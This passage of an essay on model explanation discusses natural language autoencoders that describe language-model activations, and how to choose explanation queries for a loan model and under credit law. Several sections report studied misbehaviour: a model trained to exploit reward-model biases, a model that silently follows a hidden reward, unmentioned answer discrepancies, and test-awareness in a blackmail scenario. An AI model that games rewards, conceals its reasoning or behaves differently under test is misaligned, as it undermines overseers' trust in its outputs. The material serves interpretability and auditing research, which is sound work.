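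Something like the second case happened in some early experiments, where the descriptions degenerated into garbled text while the FVE went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevent this in two ways. First, they train both copies on summaries before the reinforcement learning starts. To get the summaries, they cut off passages of text at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer then learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. This initial training gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

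Reinforcement learning then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. This stage penalizes the verbalizer whenever its next-word probabilities drift from those it had after the initial training. At the end, the verbalizer still has the habits it picked up from the summaries, such as writing short paragraphs with topic headings.

The summaries and the penalty therefore make the descriptions readable, while the reward makes them accurate in the sense that the activation can be reconstructed from them. No part of the training compares a description with what the activation represents. The summaries add some true information, but only about the text, because the Claude model that writes them never sees an activation.

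A readable text could still carry a hidden code, for example in its choice of synonyms. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words. This rules out the "xq" kind of failure in these systems but not the false totals, because a false statement keeps its meaning in translation.

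### Evidence that the descriptions are informative

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 writes a second line that ends in "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the line break already mentions a rabbit, which suggests that the model plans the rhyme before it starts the line. To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference:

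Δ = AR(edited description) − AR(original description)

They then added a multiple of Δ to the model's real activation at the line break and let the model continue. When the multiple was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention worked about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

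This is good evidence that the rhyme words in the description correspond to something that influences what the model writes. It doesn't support the rest of the description, which also contained "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", a line that appears nowhere in the prompt. Because the edited description contained the word "mouse", the push may simply have made mouse-related words more likely.

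A second experiment avoids that problem. The model had to name a random odd number, but its instructions included a line of code that rewarded even ones. It almost always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and applied the difference in the same way, odd answers increased more than they did after a random push of the same kind. The edit contained no new numbers for the model to repeat. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

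The descriptions have also led researchers to a fault they had not known about. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before any obvious cue. The user later mentioned vodka, but replacing it with champagne made no difference. In five conversations with five different languages, the descriptions kept mentioning the language the model would eventually use and hardly mentioned others. The researchers guessed that somebody had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the data and found examples of this. The search could have found no such examples, so it tested the hypothesis without relying on the descriptions.

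An auditing game comes closest to measuring usefulness. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to do whatever it believed would score well with reward models, the systems that grade answers during training. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because invented documents in its training data claimed that reward models score this highly. The auditor, itself a language model, had to work out why the model behaved this way. According to Anthropic, auditors with an NLA but no access to the training data succeeded between 12 and 15 percent of the time, compared with less than 3 percent for auditors without an NLA, even when those auditors had other tools for examining the model's activations.

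The NLA did help, but the auditors, none of them human, still failed in at least 85 percent of attempts. The gain also depended on the setup. Descriptions from an NLA at a later layer included individual habits but not the motive, and an NLA gave no further benefit when auditors could search the early training data, which contained the invented documents.

Success in this game doesn't prove that the descriptions were faithful to the activations. The verbalizer began as a copy of the misaligned model, so it had also learned from the invented documents. It may have mentioned reward models because of that training, with only a hint from the activation. Such a description would still help an auditor looking for the motive, but it would mislead a researcher who wants to know what the model represented at that particular word.

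### Invented details

In a typical mistake, an NLA might correctly report that a passage on Korean history concerns the Joseon dynasty but then name a ruler or chronicle that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split descriptions into separate claims and check each against the text. For the Opus 4.6 NLA, the text supported 64 percent of claims about themes, 28 percent of claims about named entities and 24 percent of claims about details such as quotations. Most of the false claims were still related to the subject.

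Another experiment measured how much worse the reconstruction became when claims were deleted one at a time. Deleting a true claim did more damage than deleting a false one, and deleting a false but related claim did more damage than deleting an unrelated one. In the Claude models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, although the reward might be expected to reduce it because false claims contribute less to the reconstruction.

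In other models, the share of claims that the text contradicted or did not support rose as reconstruction improved, and so did the usefulness of the descriptions. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) report this in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, for which they trained NLAs for three openly available models and examined four NLAs that Anthropic had released. In the released NLAs, this share was between 76 and 93 percent. Yet a language model that read only the descriptions could answer questions about the hidden text, such as its topic or tense, with 79 to 86 percent accuracy, and could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96 percent of the time.

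In one example, the text says that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that the man's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description of the model's internal state gives his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. A reader can correctly infer from the description that the text reveals somebody's real name, but she will get the name wrong.

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reward. For activations of length 1, the lowest average error that any reconstructor can achieve after reading z is

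2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

where μ(z) is the average of all the activations that z could be describing. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. The description "it is horizontal" is true and rules out half the possibilities. But left and right average to zero, so the lowest error is still 2, the same as with no description at all, and the verbalizer earns nothing for writing it.

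Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the description and a noisy copy of the activation, then scores how well it removes the noise. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, "horizontal" is now enough to identify the original direction as right, so the description earns a reward. The table compares the methods by how accurately a model answered questions from the descriptions and by the share of claims that the text does not support.

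| Model | NLA | Questions answered correctly | Unsupported or contradicted claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Released by Anthropic | 79.4% | 92.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Retrained, standard reward | 79.7% | 83.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Released by Anthropic | 84.7% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Retrained, standard reward | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% |
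| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Retrained, standard reward | 77.5% | 81.3% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% |

Flow-NLA keeps the descriptions about as informative while making fewer unsupported claims, so informativeness and unsupported claims don't have to rise together as much as they did. Most of its claims still have no support in the text.

All these figures come from comparing descriptions with the text, because there is no known meaning of an activation to compare them with. This method can count a true statement about the model as an invention. In the language-switching case, the user wrote in English, so a judge with only the text would probably have marked "the user is a native Russian speaker" as unsupported. The text didn't support it, but the model seems to have represented it anyway, which is why the description was so valuable. The error rates are therefore a warning about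 how freely a verbalizer invents things, but they don't measure how often it is wrong about the model's state.

### A verbalizer trained on false descriptions

If the reward favoured true descriptions, it should correct a verbalizer that starts out with false ones. Two researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B in mid-2026, in a replication that Lek and colleagues cite. They used Anthropic's released code and trained one NLA normally. For another, they told Claude to work out what a model would be attending to in each passage and then write something related but false. For example, given an announcement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude claimed that the craft came from fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages.

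Once both NLAs were trained, the researchers ran them on 1,000 new passages. Claude Opus 4.8 divided the descriptions into claims and judged how many were "plausible", which in this study means true of the input text rather than convincing to a reader. For example, if a passage is about greyhounds, the claim that it is about dogs is plausible.

| | Normal summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
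| FVE after initial training | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after initial training | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

By the end of training, the NLA trained on false summaries reconstructed activations almost as well as the normal one, although it made true claims about a tenth as often. Reinforcement learning made its descriptions slightly more truthful, but made the normal NLA's descriptions much less truthful. Nobody could have told from the final FVE scores alone which NLA had been trained on false summaries.

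The reward does remove some kinds of nonsense. In another run, the researchers ended every summary with the same irrelevant statement, that Carthage must be destroyed. The verbalizer stopped repeating it within the first 12 percent of the reinforcement learning. Because the statement was the same for every activation, it gave the reconstructor no information and took up space in a description limited to 150 tokens (words or parts of words). The reward doesn't discourage a false claim that varies with the text if the claim gives the reconstructor useful information.

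The researchers suggest two ways in which mostly false descriptions could still work. First, the reconstructor could get most of its information from the few true parts. Claude usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly even when told to lie, and an NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which concerns that last word, reached an FVE of 0.67. Second, the false claims could follow a pattern, as the false totals do in the loan example, and the reconstructor could learn to decode it.

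The experiment proves that an NLA can have a high FVE even when almost all its claims about the text are false. It is much weaker evidence about the NLAs that Anthropic uses. The researchers studied one small, fairly old model and used a fifth as many documents as Anthropic did, and the claims from even their normal NLA were far less accurate than those from the NLA for Opus 4.6. They relied on a language model to judge the claims and, like Lek and colleagues, could compare them only with the text. Nobody has shown that a large model's NLA would recover so completely from false summaries.

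### Identifying a state and describing it

The false summaries raise the question of what a good reconstruction score shows. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that it shows only that the text identifies the activation, as a description of someone's shirt lets you find him in a crowd, and not that what the text says about the activation is true.

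In a hypothetical example, a description makes two claims about a state: it becomes active on apologetic words such as "unfortunately", and its role is to make the model break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the mention of apologetic words to find the right numbers. But a safety researcher wants to know what the state does, which is the subject of the second claim. If we replace that claim with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score changes only as far as the new words change the reconstruction. A false claim that barely changes the reconstruction will score about as well as the true one.

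Program B gives a case we can check. Our applicant has no guarantor, and her stored total is 2. The description "The total is 2, because she has a guarantor" would still get a perfect score, because any reconstructor that reads the first half will return exactly 2. But the stated reason is false, and she might act on it.

Šekrst and Geld contrast this with an experiment in which an earlier Claude model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers believed that an internal feature represented Texas. When they replaced it with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". This result would have been unlikely if they had been wrong about the feature. Changing a model's internal state tests a claim about what that state does, unlike rebuilding the state from a sentence.

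In the rhyme experiment, editing the description changed the model's behaviour, which may seem to contradict Šekrst and Geld's argument. They reply that this evidence came from intervening in the model and observing what it wrote, not from the reconstruction score. This seems right, and it means their argument is directed at the score rather than at every use of an NLA. They also interpret the even-numbers experiment more cautiously than its designers, who took it as evidence of a belief about the reward. The same result would follow if the state represented the instructions or a tendency towards a particular answer.

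Their examples are hypothetical, but *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested a similar distinction on an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The test compared pairs of descriptions by how closely the reconstructor could reproduce the real activation from each. The original description did better in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of activations from other conversations. It did better in 60.2 percent of comparisons with copies of itself in which one claim had been changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright", where guessing would give 50 percent. With only 35 conversations, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 47 to 73 percent, so the true figure may be no better than chance.

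The reconstructor was also more sensitive to wording than to content. Changing one claim increased its error, measured as an angle between activations, by 0.06 degrees on average, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees.

Denamganaï had to assume that the original description was true, which is doubtful because Lek and colleagues found no support for 92.6 percent of the claims from the NLA that Anthropic released for the same model. Some comparisons may have been between two false claims, in which case there is no reason for the original to score better. The test confirms that the score is a poor way to check individual claims, but it covers only claims about the conversation. Nobody has run a comparable test on claims about what a state does.

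Even a true claim about an activation may not be the kind of claim that Šekrst and Geld have in mind. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges whether each claim in a description is true of the activation, but explicitly not whether it describes what the model goes on to compute. "The total is 2" would pass this test. "The total of 2 is why she got the loan" makes a further claim, and testing it would require changing the total.

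### Reading for themes and checking elsewhere

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't treat the reconstruction score as proof. They advise reading the descriptions for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring positions, and confirming anything important by another method. When they analysed claims about the text, themes were right more often than details, and recurring claims more often than isolated ones. But recurrence isn't independent confirmation, because the same verbalizer writes all the descriptions and could make the same mistake at every position.

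A test with a rigged calculator shows what the second method adds. The model had to solve a sum whose answer is 491, but the calculator returned 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. They also referred to deception, though only at the point where the model gave its answer. The researchers then used attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal feature contributes to an output. The graphs confirmed that the model had computed the answer in advance and relied on that answer more than on the tool's. They did not confirm any intention to deceive, and the researchers concluded that the model was probably registering the discrepancy rather than planning to mislead.

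A description is harder to confirm when it concerns something the model never says. Anthropic uses NLAs to look for signs that Claude suspects it is being tested, because tests are worthless if a model behaves well only during them. The descriptions contained such signs on 26 percent of the problems in a well-known programming benchmark and in less than 1 percent of ordinary conversations, but nobody can directly check whether Claude had this suspicion.

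Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore changed things that ought to affect whether the model suspects it is being tested. They compared tests with real use, pushed the model's activations towards or away from a direction associated with being tested, and rewrote test questions to look more realistic. Signs of suspicion generally became more or less frequent as they had predicted. The exception was a test in which the model could blackmail an engineer, where its responses voiced suspicion more often than the NLA detected it. The researchers attribute this to having sampled only 50 positions in each long response, but descriptions of positions right next to the voiced suspicion did not mention it either.

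Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use. They doubt that these experiments show it to be a belief about being tested, since a state that represented artificial wording or a benchmark's format would change in the same way. More broadly, they object that the advice to confirm findings elsewhere works best where people need NLAs least. For example, training data can establish why a model answered in Russian, but there may be no such record for a hidden aim that nobody deliberately trained a model to have.

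The complaint is a serious one, but such descriptions can still be useful. A description that suggests deception can give an investigator a reason to run more tests, and a method that raises well-founded suspicions more often than chance saves work, as it did in the auditing game. But the description doesn't prove that the model is deceptive, and she can't rule out deception just because a description doesn't mention it.

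Šekrst and Geld propose reporting claims that identify a state separately from claims about what it does, and marking the latter as hypotheses until someone tests them. They would also publish, next to every description, the error rate for claims about the text as a minimum estimate of how often the other claims are wrong. The evidence doesn't support treating that rate as a minimum, because the other claims could be wrong more or less often.

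Their suggested test adapts the rhyme experiment. An investigator edits the clause and runs both versions through the reconstructor. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the score gave the clause no support. If it changes, she adds the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation and checks whether the model behaves as the edited clause predicts. Success would be evidence about what the state does, but failure would be harder to interpret, because the edit from "rabbit" to "mouse" failed about half the time.

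## How to choose the query

An explanation query is easier to make both faithful and useful if designers start with the decision the reader has to make. Designers often install a tool that produces attributions or heat maps first, then look for people who might want them. Similarly, someone who reads a description of a model's activations gets an answer first and must then work out which of her questions it answers.

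### From a decision to a query

Usefulness depends on the reader and the task, so a designer has to settle both before she can compare queries. She also has to fix an exact question before she can check the answer against the model. This gives an order of work:

1. Name the reader and the decision she has to make.
2. Write down what she must know about the model to decide well.
3. Choose the query whose exact answer is that knowledge, and specify which inputs count as possible.
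4. Check on the model that the computed answer is true.
5. Show the answer to real readers and find out what they conclude from it.
6. Tell the reader what the answer does not show.

The hardest part of choosing a query is usually writing down what the reader must know. It helps to imagine the possible answers and what she would do after each. If she would do the same thing whatever the answer, she doesn't need it. For example, a clerk who has to carry out every decision the model makes can't use an explanation to decide better. Imagining the answers also exposes questions that aren't about the model, such as whether a borrower will repay.

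If the exact answer takes too much computation, the designer can approximate it. She can at least measure how far off the approximation is, because she knows what she is approximating.

### Why neither check replaces the other

Checking an answer against the model cannot show whether people will misread it, because the check involves no readers. The sufficient reason {I = 1, D = 1} passes this check, but it could lead our applicant to believe that the bank never lends to people with a bad record.

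A study with readers can just as easily miss that an explanation is false. Suppose the bank tells everyone it refuses that the model considers only whether they have a guarantor, and ignores income and repayment records. Researchers recruit refused applicants who can all find a guarantor, and count how many get the loan next time. Everyone who finds one succeeds, so the explanation looks excellent. But it is false, and a man with a high income and a bad repayment record who can't find a guarantor will give up, although clearing his record would have been enough to get the loan.

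The designer should check an explanation against the model before testing it on readers, since there is no point in recruiting people to read a false answer. The first check takes little effort because a program can compare the explanation with the model on thousands of inputs. She could try to combine the two checks by asking readers to predict the model's decisions, as Hase and Bansal did, but a person will answer a few dozen questions at most. If readers predict badly, she also can't tell from their score whether to repair the computation or the wording.

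### An applicant who wants approval next time

Suppose the bank refuses a woman with a low income, a bad record and no guarantor. Before she reapplies, she needs to know which changes would get her approved. Her query should ask for every minimal change that would reverse the refusal, meaning a change that would no longer work if any part of it were left out. There are two such changes. She can find a guarantor, or she can both raise her income and clear her record. Many tools would return only the smaller change, finding a guarantor, which doesn't help if she knows nobody who would act as one.

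It would be a mistake to answer her question, "Why did you refuse me?", literally by giving her the smallest sufficient reason. One such reason is {I = 0, G = 0}, because the model refuses everyone who has a low income and no guarantor. This is short and true, but she will probably read it as a list of things to put right. If she raises only her income, the bank will refuse her again because of her record. If she also finds a guarantor, she will have done more than she needed to.

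This happens because every sufficient reason contains at least one input from each way of reversing the decision. Here, the sufficient reason contains all of one remedy (the guarantor) and half of the other (the income).

The bank can check how people read the list by asking refused applicants what they would do next and running the model on the resulting applications. It should also tell them that the list describes the current model, which the bank may replace before they reapply, and that approval doesn't mean they can afford the loan.

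### An auditor who asks about one input

Suppose an auditor worries that the bank favours people with well-off relatives, who can find a guarantor more easily. To decide whether to investigate further, she must know whether having a guarantor ever changes a decision. Her query is whether any two applicants who differ only in whether they have a guarantor get different decisions.

In the loan model, the decisions differ in three of the four such pairs. One such difference proves that the input matters, but proving that it never matters requires checking every pair.

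An accurate summary of the model would mislead her. The loan officer's rule, "income and record", matches the model's decisions on nearly all the bank's files without mentioning guarantors. She might conclude that the model ignores guarantors, but the rule can omit them and still match nearly every file because so few applicants have one.

Her answer doesn't show that the effect is unlawful or unfair, and a negative answer wouldn't show that the bank's decisions are lawful and fair. If a model receives an applicant's postcode but not their ethnicity, changing the ethnicity alone can't change any decision, yet the model may still reject applicants from one group far more often. She would have to compare approval rates between groups to find out.

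### A developer looking for errors

A query can show a developer where to look for bad decisions, but no query about the model alone can establish that a decision is bad, because an error is a mismatch between the model and the world. The developer can ask for every combination of values that guarantees approval for anyone who has it, and that would no longer do so if any value were removed.

The loan model approves applicants who have either a high income and a clean record, or a guarantor. The second condition may surprise someone reviewing the model, since it covers people with a low income and a bad record. The reviewer can then look up how many of these people's loans were repaid, whether by them or by their guarantors.

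Explanations of recent decisions may all be true and still miss a problem that affects few applicants. Suppose he reads 20, chosen at random. If 4 in 100 applicants bring a guarantor, there is a 44 percent chance (0.96²⁰) that none of the 20 had one. He would then see nothing unusual and might declare the model sound.

In a larger model, the full list could be far too long to read. He could restrict it to combinations of one or two inputs, but then he would miss errors that arise only when several inputs occur together.

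### Running the model instead of explaining it

All three readers could get their answers by running the loan model on the eight possible applicants. Bilodeau and colleagues propose something similar for large models. Their impossibility theorem limits what people can learn from attributions about how the output changes near an input, but anyone with access to the model can measure those changes directly by running it on enough altered inputs.

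An engineer who suspects that a model reacts to a watermark first decides how far to change the watermark's pixels (δ) and how large a change in the output counts as a reaction (ε). She then sets the pixels to random values within that range, runs the model, and repeats this n times. If the output ever changes by at least ε from its original value, she concludes that the model reacts to the watermark.

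If the model ignores these pixels, its output never changes, so there are no false alarms. If the model does react, she misses it only when all n random settings fall where the output stays put. Bilodeau and colleagues assume a limit L on how steeply the output can change. A reaction of size ε then can't be confined to a single point, and for p pixels they give the probability of finding it as

1 − (1 − (2ε / Lδ)ᵖ)ⁿ

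In their example, the pixels change by up to 5 percent, a reaction means a change of more than 1 percent in the output, and L is 1, so 2ε / Lδ is 0.4. For one pixel, five runs give a 92 percent chance of finding a reaction. For ten pixels, 0.4¹⁰ is about 0.0001, and a 90 percent chance requires about 22,000 runs, which Bilodeau and colleagues round to 20,000. Twenty pixels would require more than 200 million runs.

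Even these figures are optimistic, because the formula assumes that the reaction peaks well inside the range. If the output starts to rise only near the end of the range, the fraction can fall to 0.2. One pixel then takes 11 runs, and ten pixels take about 22 million. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any procedure that only runs the model needs a number of runs that grows exponentially with the number of features.

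Many readers don't need a worst-case guarantee. The auditor can draw real applicants at random, run the model on each with and without a guarantor, and compare the two decisions. If the guarantor changes the decision for one applicant in 100, a sample of 300, which takes 600 runs, has a 95 percent chance of including at least one such applicant, however many inputs the model has. She would probably miss an effect on one applicant in 10,000.

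Testing a single feature takes few model runs. To establish the right answers in their experiments, Bilodeau and colleagues made 20 altered copies of each example per feature and compared the average output when the feature went up with the average when it went down. For a table with ten features, that is 200 runs per example. Their SHAP estimates for tables averaged over 100 samples of the data and 500 samples of feature subsets, which can mean up to 50,000 runs. SHAP is meant for dividing up a prediction among features, but for someone who only wants to know which direction helps, it takes more computation and gives a worse answer.

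Changing one feature at a time can miss changes that only matter in combination. The refused woman would still be refused with only a higher income or only a clean record, but she would get the loan with both. She also can't run the bank's model herself, so the bank has to run it for her or give her a tool that does.

### Readers who do not know their question

The procedure seems to assume that people know what they want to ask, but they often don't. An applicant may only feel that the refusal was unfair, and a developer can't ask about a fault he hasn't thought of.

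This is partly why the procedure starts from a decision. The refused woman may be unable to formulate a query, but she knows she wants the loan, and a designer can work out the query from that. Designers can also prompt people with examples. For *Questioning the AI* (2020), Liao, Gruen and Miller interviewed 20 designers of AI products and compiled a bank of questions users might ask. Its headings include "Why", "Why not", "What if", "How to be that" and "How to still be this", and it also has questions about the system's data, performance and overall logic.

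The refused woman's question is "How to be that", and she might recognize it in a list even if she would not have thought of it herself. But the question bank is written in ordinary language, so somebody still has to choose a formal version of each question, and they could choose the wrong one.

The query "How to still be this" would suit our approved applicant, who expects a pay cut and wants to keep her loan. One formal version is the maximum change allowed, which is the largest number of inputs that can change while the decision stays the same. For her the answer is three, because the model also approves a person with a low income, a bad record and a guarantor. She might conclude that she is safe whatever happens, but losing her income alone would make the model reject her. She needs to know the smallest change that reverses the decision, which is one input.

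The developer's problem is harder because he doesn't yet have a specific decision to work back from. He is exploring, so he needs broad queries whose answers may surprise him, and he should treat those answers as leads. Once he suspects guarantors, he has a definite question and can follow the procedure.

### Languages for stating queries

Most tools offer a fixed set of explanations. With a query language, users describe the answer they want and the software finds it, as with a database. *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability* (Arenas, Baez and colleagues, 2021) proposes such a language, FOIL, for models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs.

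FOIL works with partial inputs, in which some values are blank (⊥). It has two basic statements. The first, Pos(x), means that x is complete and the model classifies it as positive. The second, x ⊆ y, means that y agrees with x wherever x is filled in. Users combine these with "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there is".

In their example, a bank's model has seven inputs, and a user asks whether it could approve somebody who is married and has no children. In FOIL this becomes

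∃x (Pos(x) ∧ (⊥, ⊥, ⊥, ⊥, 0, 1, ⊥) ⊆ x)

which means that there is an approved applicant whose fifth input is 0 and whose sixth is 1. In our loan model, {I = 1, D = 1} is a sufficient reason for approval because every complete y with (1, 1, ⊥) ⊆ y satisfies Pos(y).

FOIL's answers are faithful because its statements are defined in terms of the model itself. The difficulty is computing them quickly, because a model with n inputs has 3ⁿ partial inputs, which is 27 for the loan model and more than 200 trillion for a model with 30 inputs. *A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees* (2023), which builds on FOIL, uses the complete table of partial inputs only to define what a query means, not as something a computer should construct.

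Software therefore has to exploit the structure of the model. Arenas and colleagues prove that queries that only test whether something exists are fast on decision trees, but that at least one simple FOIL query is intractable even there. They also built a prototype with a friendlier syntax for decision trees trained with standard software, and report that its performance on synthetic and real data supports practical use.

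FOIL also cannot define the sufficient reason with the fewest inputs, even for decision trees, as Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026) prove in *EXPLAINER*. Suppose a model has two blocks of inputs and approves an applicant when all the inputs in at least one block are 1. An applicant whose inputs are all 1 has two irreducible sufficient reasons, one for each block, and the smaller block gives the shorter one. When the blocks are large and differ in size by a single input, a formula of fixed length can't determine which is smaller.

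Their new language, ExplAIner, adds a statement that compares how many values two partial inputs have filled in. It can then express smallest sufficient reasons, smallest changes and the maximum change allowed. It can also express whether an input occurs in every sufficient reason for a decision, or in at least one irreducible one. The auditor could write her query as

∃x (only G is blank in x, and not AllPos(x), and not AllNeg(x))

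AllPos(x) means that the model approves x however the blanks are filled in, and AllNeg(x) means that it refuses x however they are filled in. If neither holds when only the guarantor is blank, the outcome depends on the guarantor.

To limit the computation needed, ExplAIner restricts how users may combine "for all" and "there is". A computer can then check any given query with a fixed number of calls to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. This holds for models on which AllPos and AllNeg are fast to check. Decision trees and some kinds of logical circuit qualify, but neural networks in general do not. Even when the number of calls is fixed, a single call may take a long time.

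Checking a proposed explanation is easier than finding one. Arenas and colleagues define a smaller language, Opt-FOIL, for finding explanations. The number of solver calls it needs grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A user can ask for a reason that two applicants share, or for a reason different from the one she already has, which would let the developer work through the reasons one at a time.

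These languages let people ask questions that no designer anticipated, but only if they can write logic or have an interface that writes it for them. They also don't prevent anyone from choosing the wrong query, since the largest allowed change is as easy to request as the smallest.

### A question set by law

When American lenders refuse someone credit, the law sets the question they must answer. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives the applicant a right to the specific reasons, and Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to indicate the principal ones. The official commentary on the regulation advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. It also lets a lender write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short.

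The law thus states the question in words but does not fully specify the formal query. For scoring systems, the commentary accepts more than one method, such as naming the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average for all applicants.

We can apply this to the refused woman. Suppose the bank uses program B, the points version of its model, in which a guarantor counts double. If 60 percent of applicants have a high income, 70 percent a clean record and 4 percent a guarantor, the average scores are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.08. She scored zero on all three, so her record ranks first, her income second and the missing guarantor a distant third.

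These reasons accurately report where she fell furthest below other applicants. But if she clears her record and reapplies, the bank will refuse her again, even though a guarantor alone would have got her approved. If half of all applicants brought guarantors, the average score for that factor would be 1, and the missing guarantor would be the first reason on her list, with no change in the model.

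*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2020) compares the two approaches. Principal reasons identify what counted against an applicant, so a counterfactual explanation is closer to what someone planning to reapply needs.

But Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan argue that both depend on assumptions that often fail. A change in an input may not match any action a person can take. "Raise your income", for example, doesn't name a specific action as "close this account" does. A tool that uses only data can't determine whether finding a guarantor is easier for her than earning more. A second job would also affect the rest of her life. The model may change before she returns. Whoever chooses which few inputs to mention also has considerable power over what she learns.

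A lender can address some of this by giving the required reasons and adding a list of changes that would have led to approval. The list can't replace the reasons, because an applicant who wants to challenge a mistake in her file needs to know what counted against her, even if changing something else would be the quickest way to get a loan.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which issues Regulation B, said in a 2022 circular that lenders who use complex models must still give specific reasons. In 2023 it added that a lender may not tick the nearest reason on a sample form if that isn't the real one. The Bureau can withdraw its circulars and amend its regulation, so lenders have to check the current versions. Only Congress can change the duty to give specific reasons, because it is in the Act itself.

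### Choosing by convenience

Many people choose a method partly because it is easy to implement. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 18 of the 34 respondents (52.9 percent) gave this as a reason for their choice. A team with a deadline may feel it has no time for six steps and a user study.

Convenience is a poor basis for choosing which question to ask about a model, though it is a good one for choosing between tools that answer the same question. This is partly because the people who save time are not the people harmed by a poor choice. The bank's developers save a week by installing a standard attribution tool, while the applicants who misread its output spend months improving the wrong thing.

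The procedure can also take less work than it seems to. In an afternoon, a team can name the reader and write down what she needs. A first check with five or six readers will often reveal a bad misreading, though it can't show how common the misreading is. If an applicant wants to know what one particular change would do, the bank can make that change in her application and run the model again, without any explanation tool.
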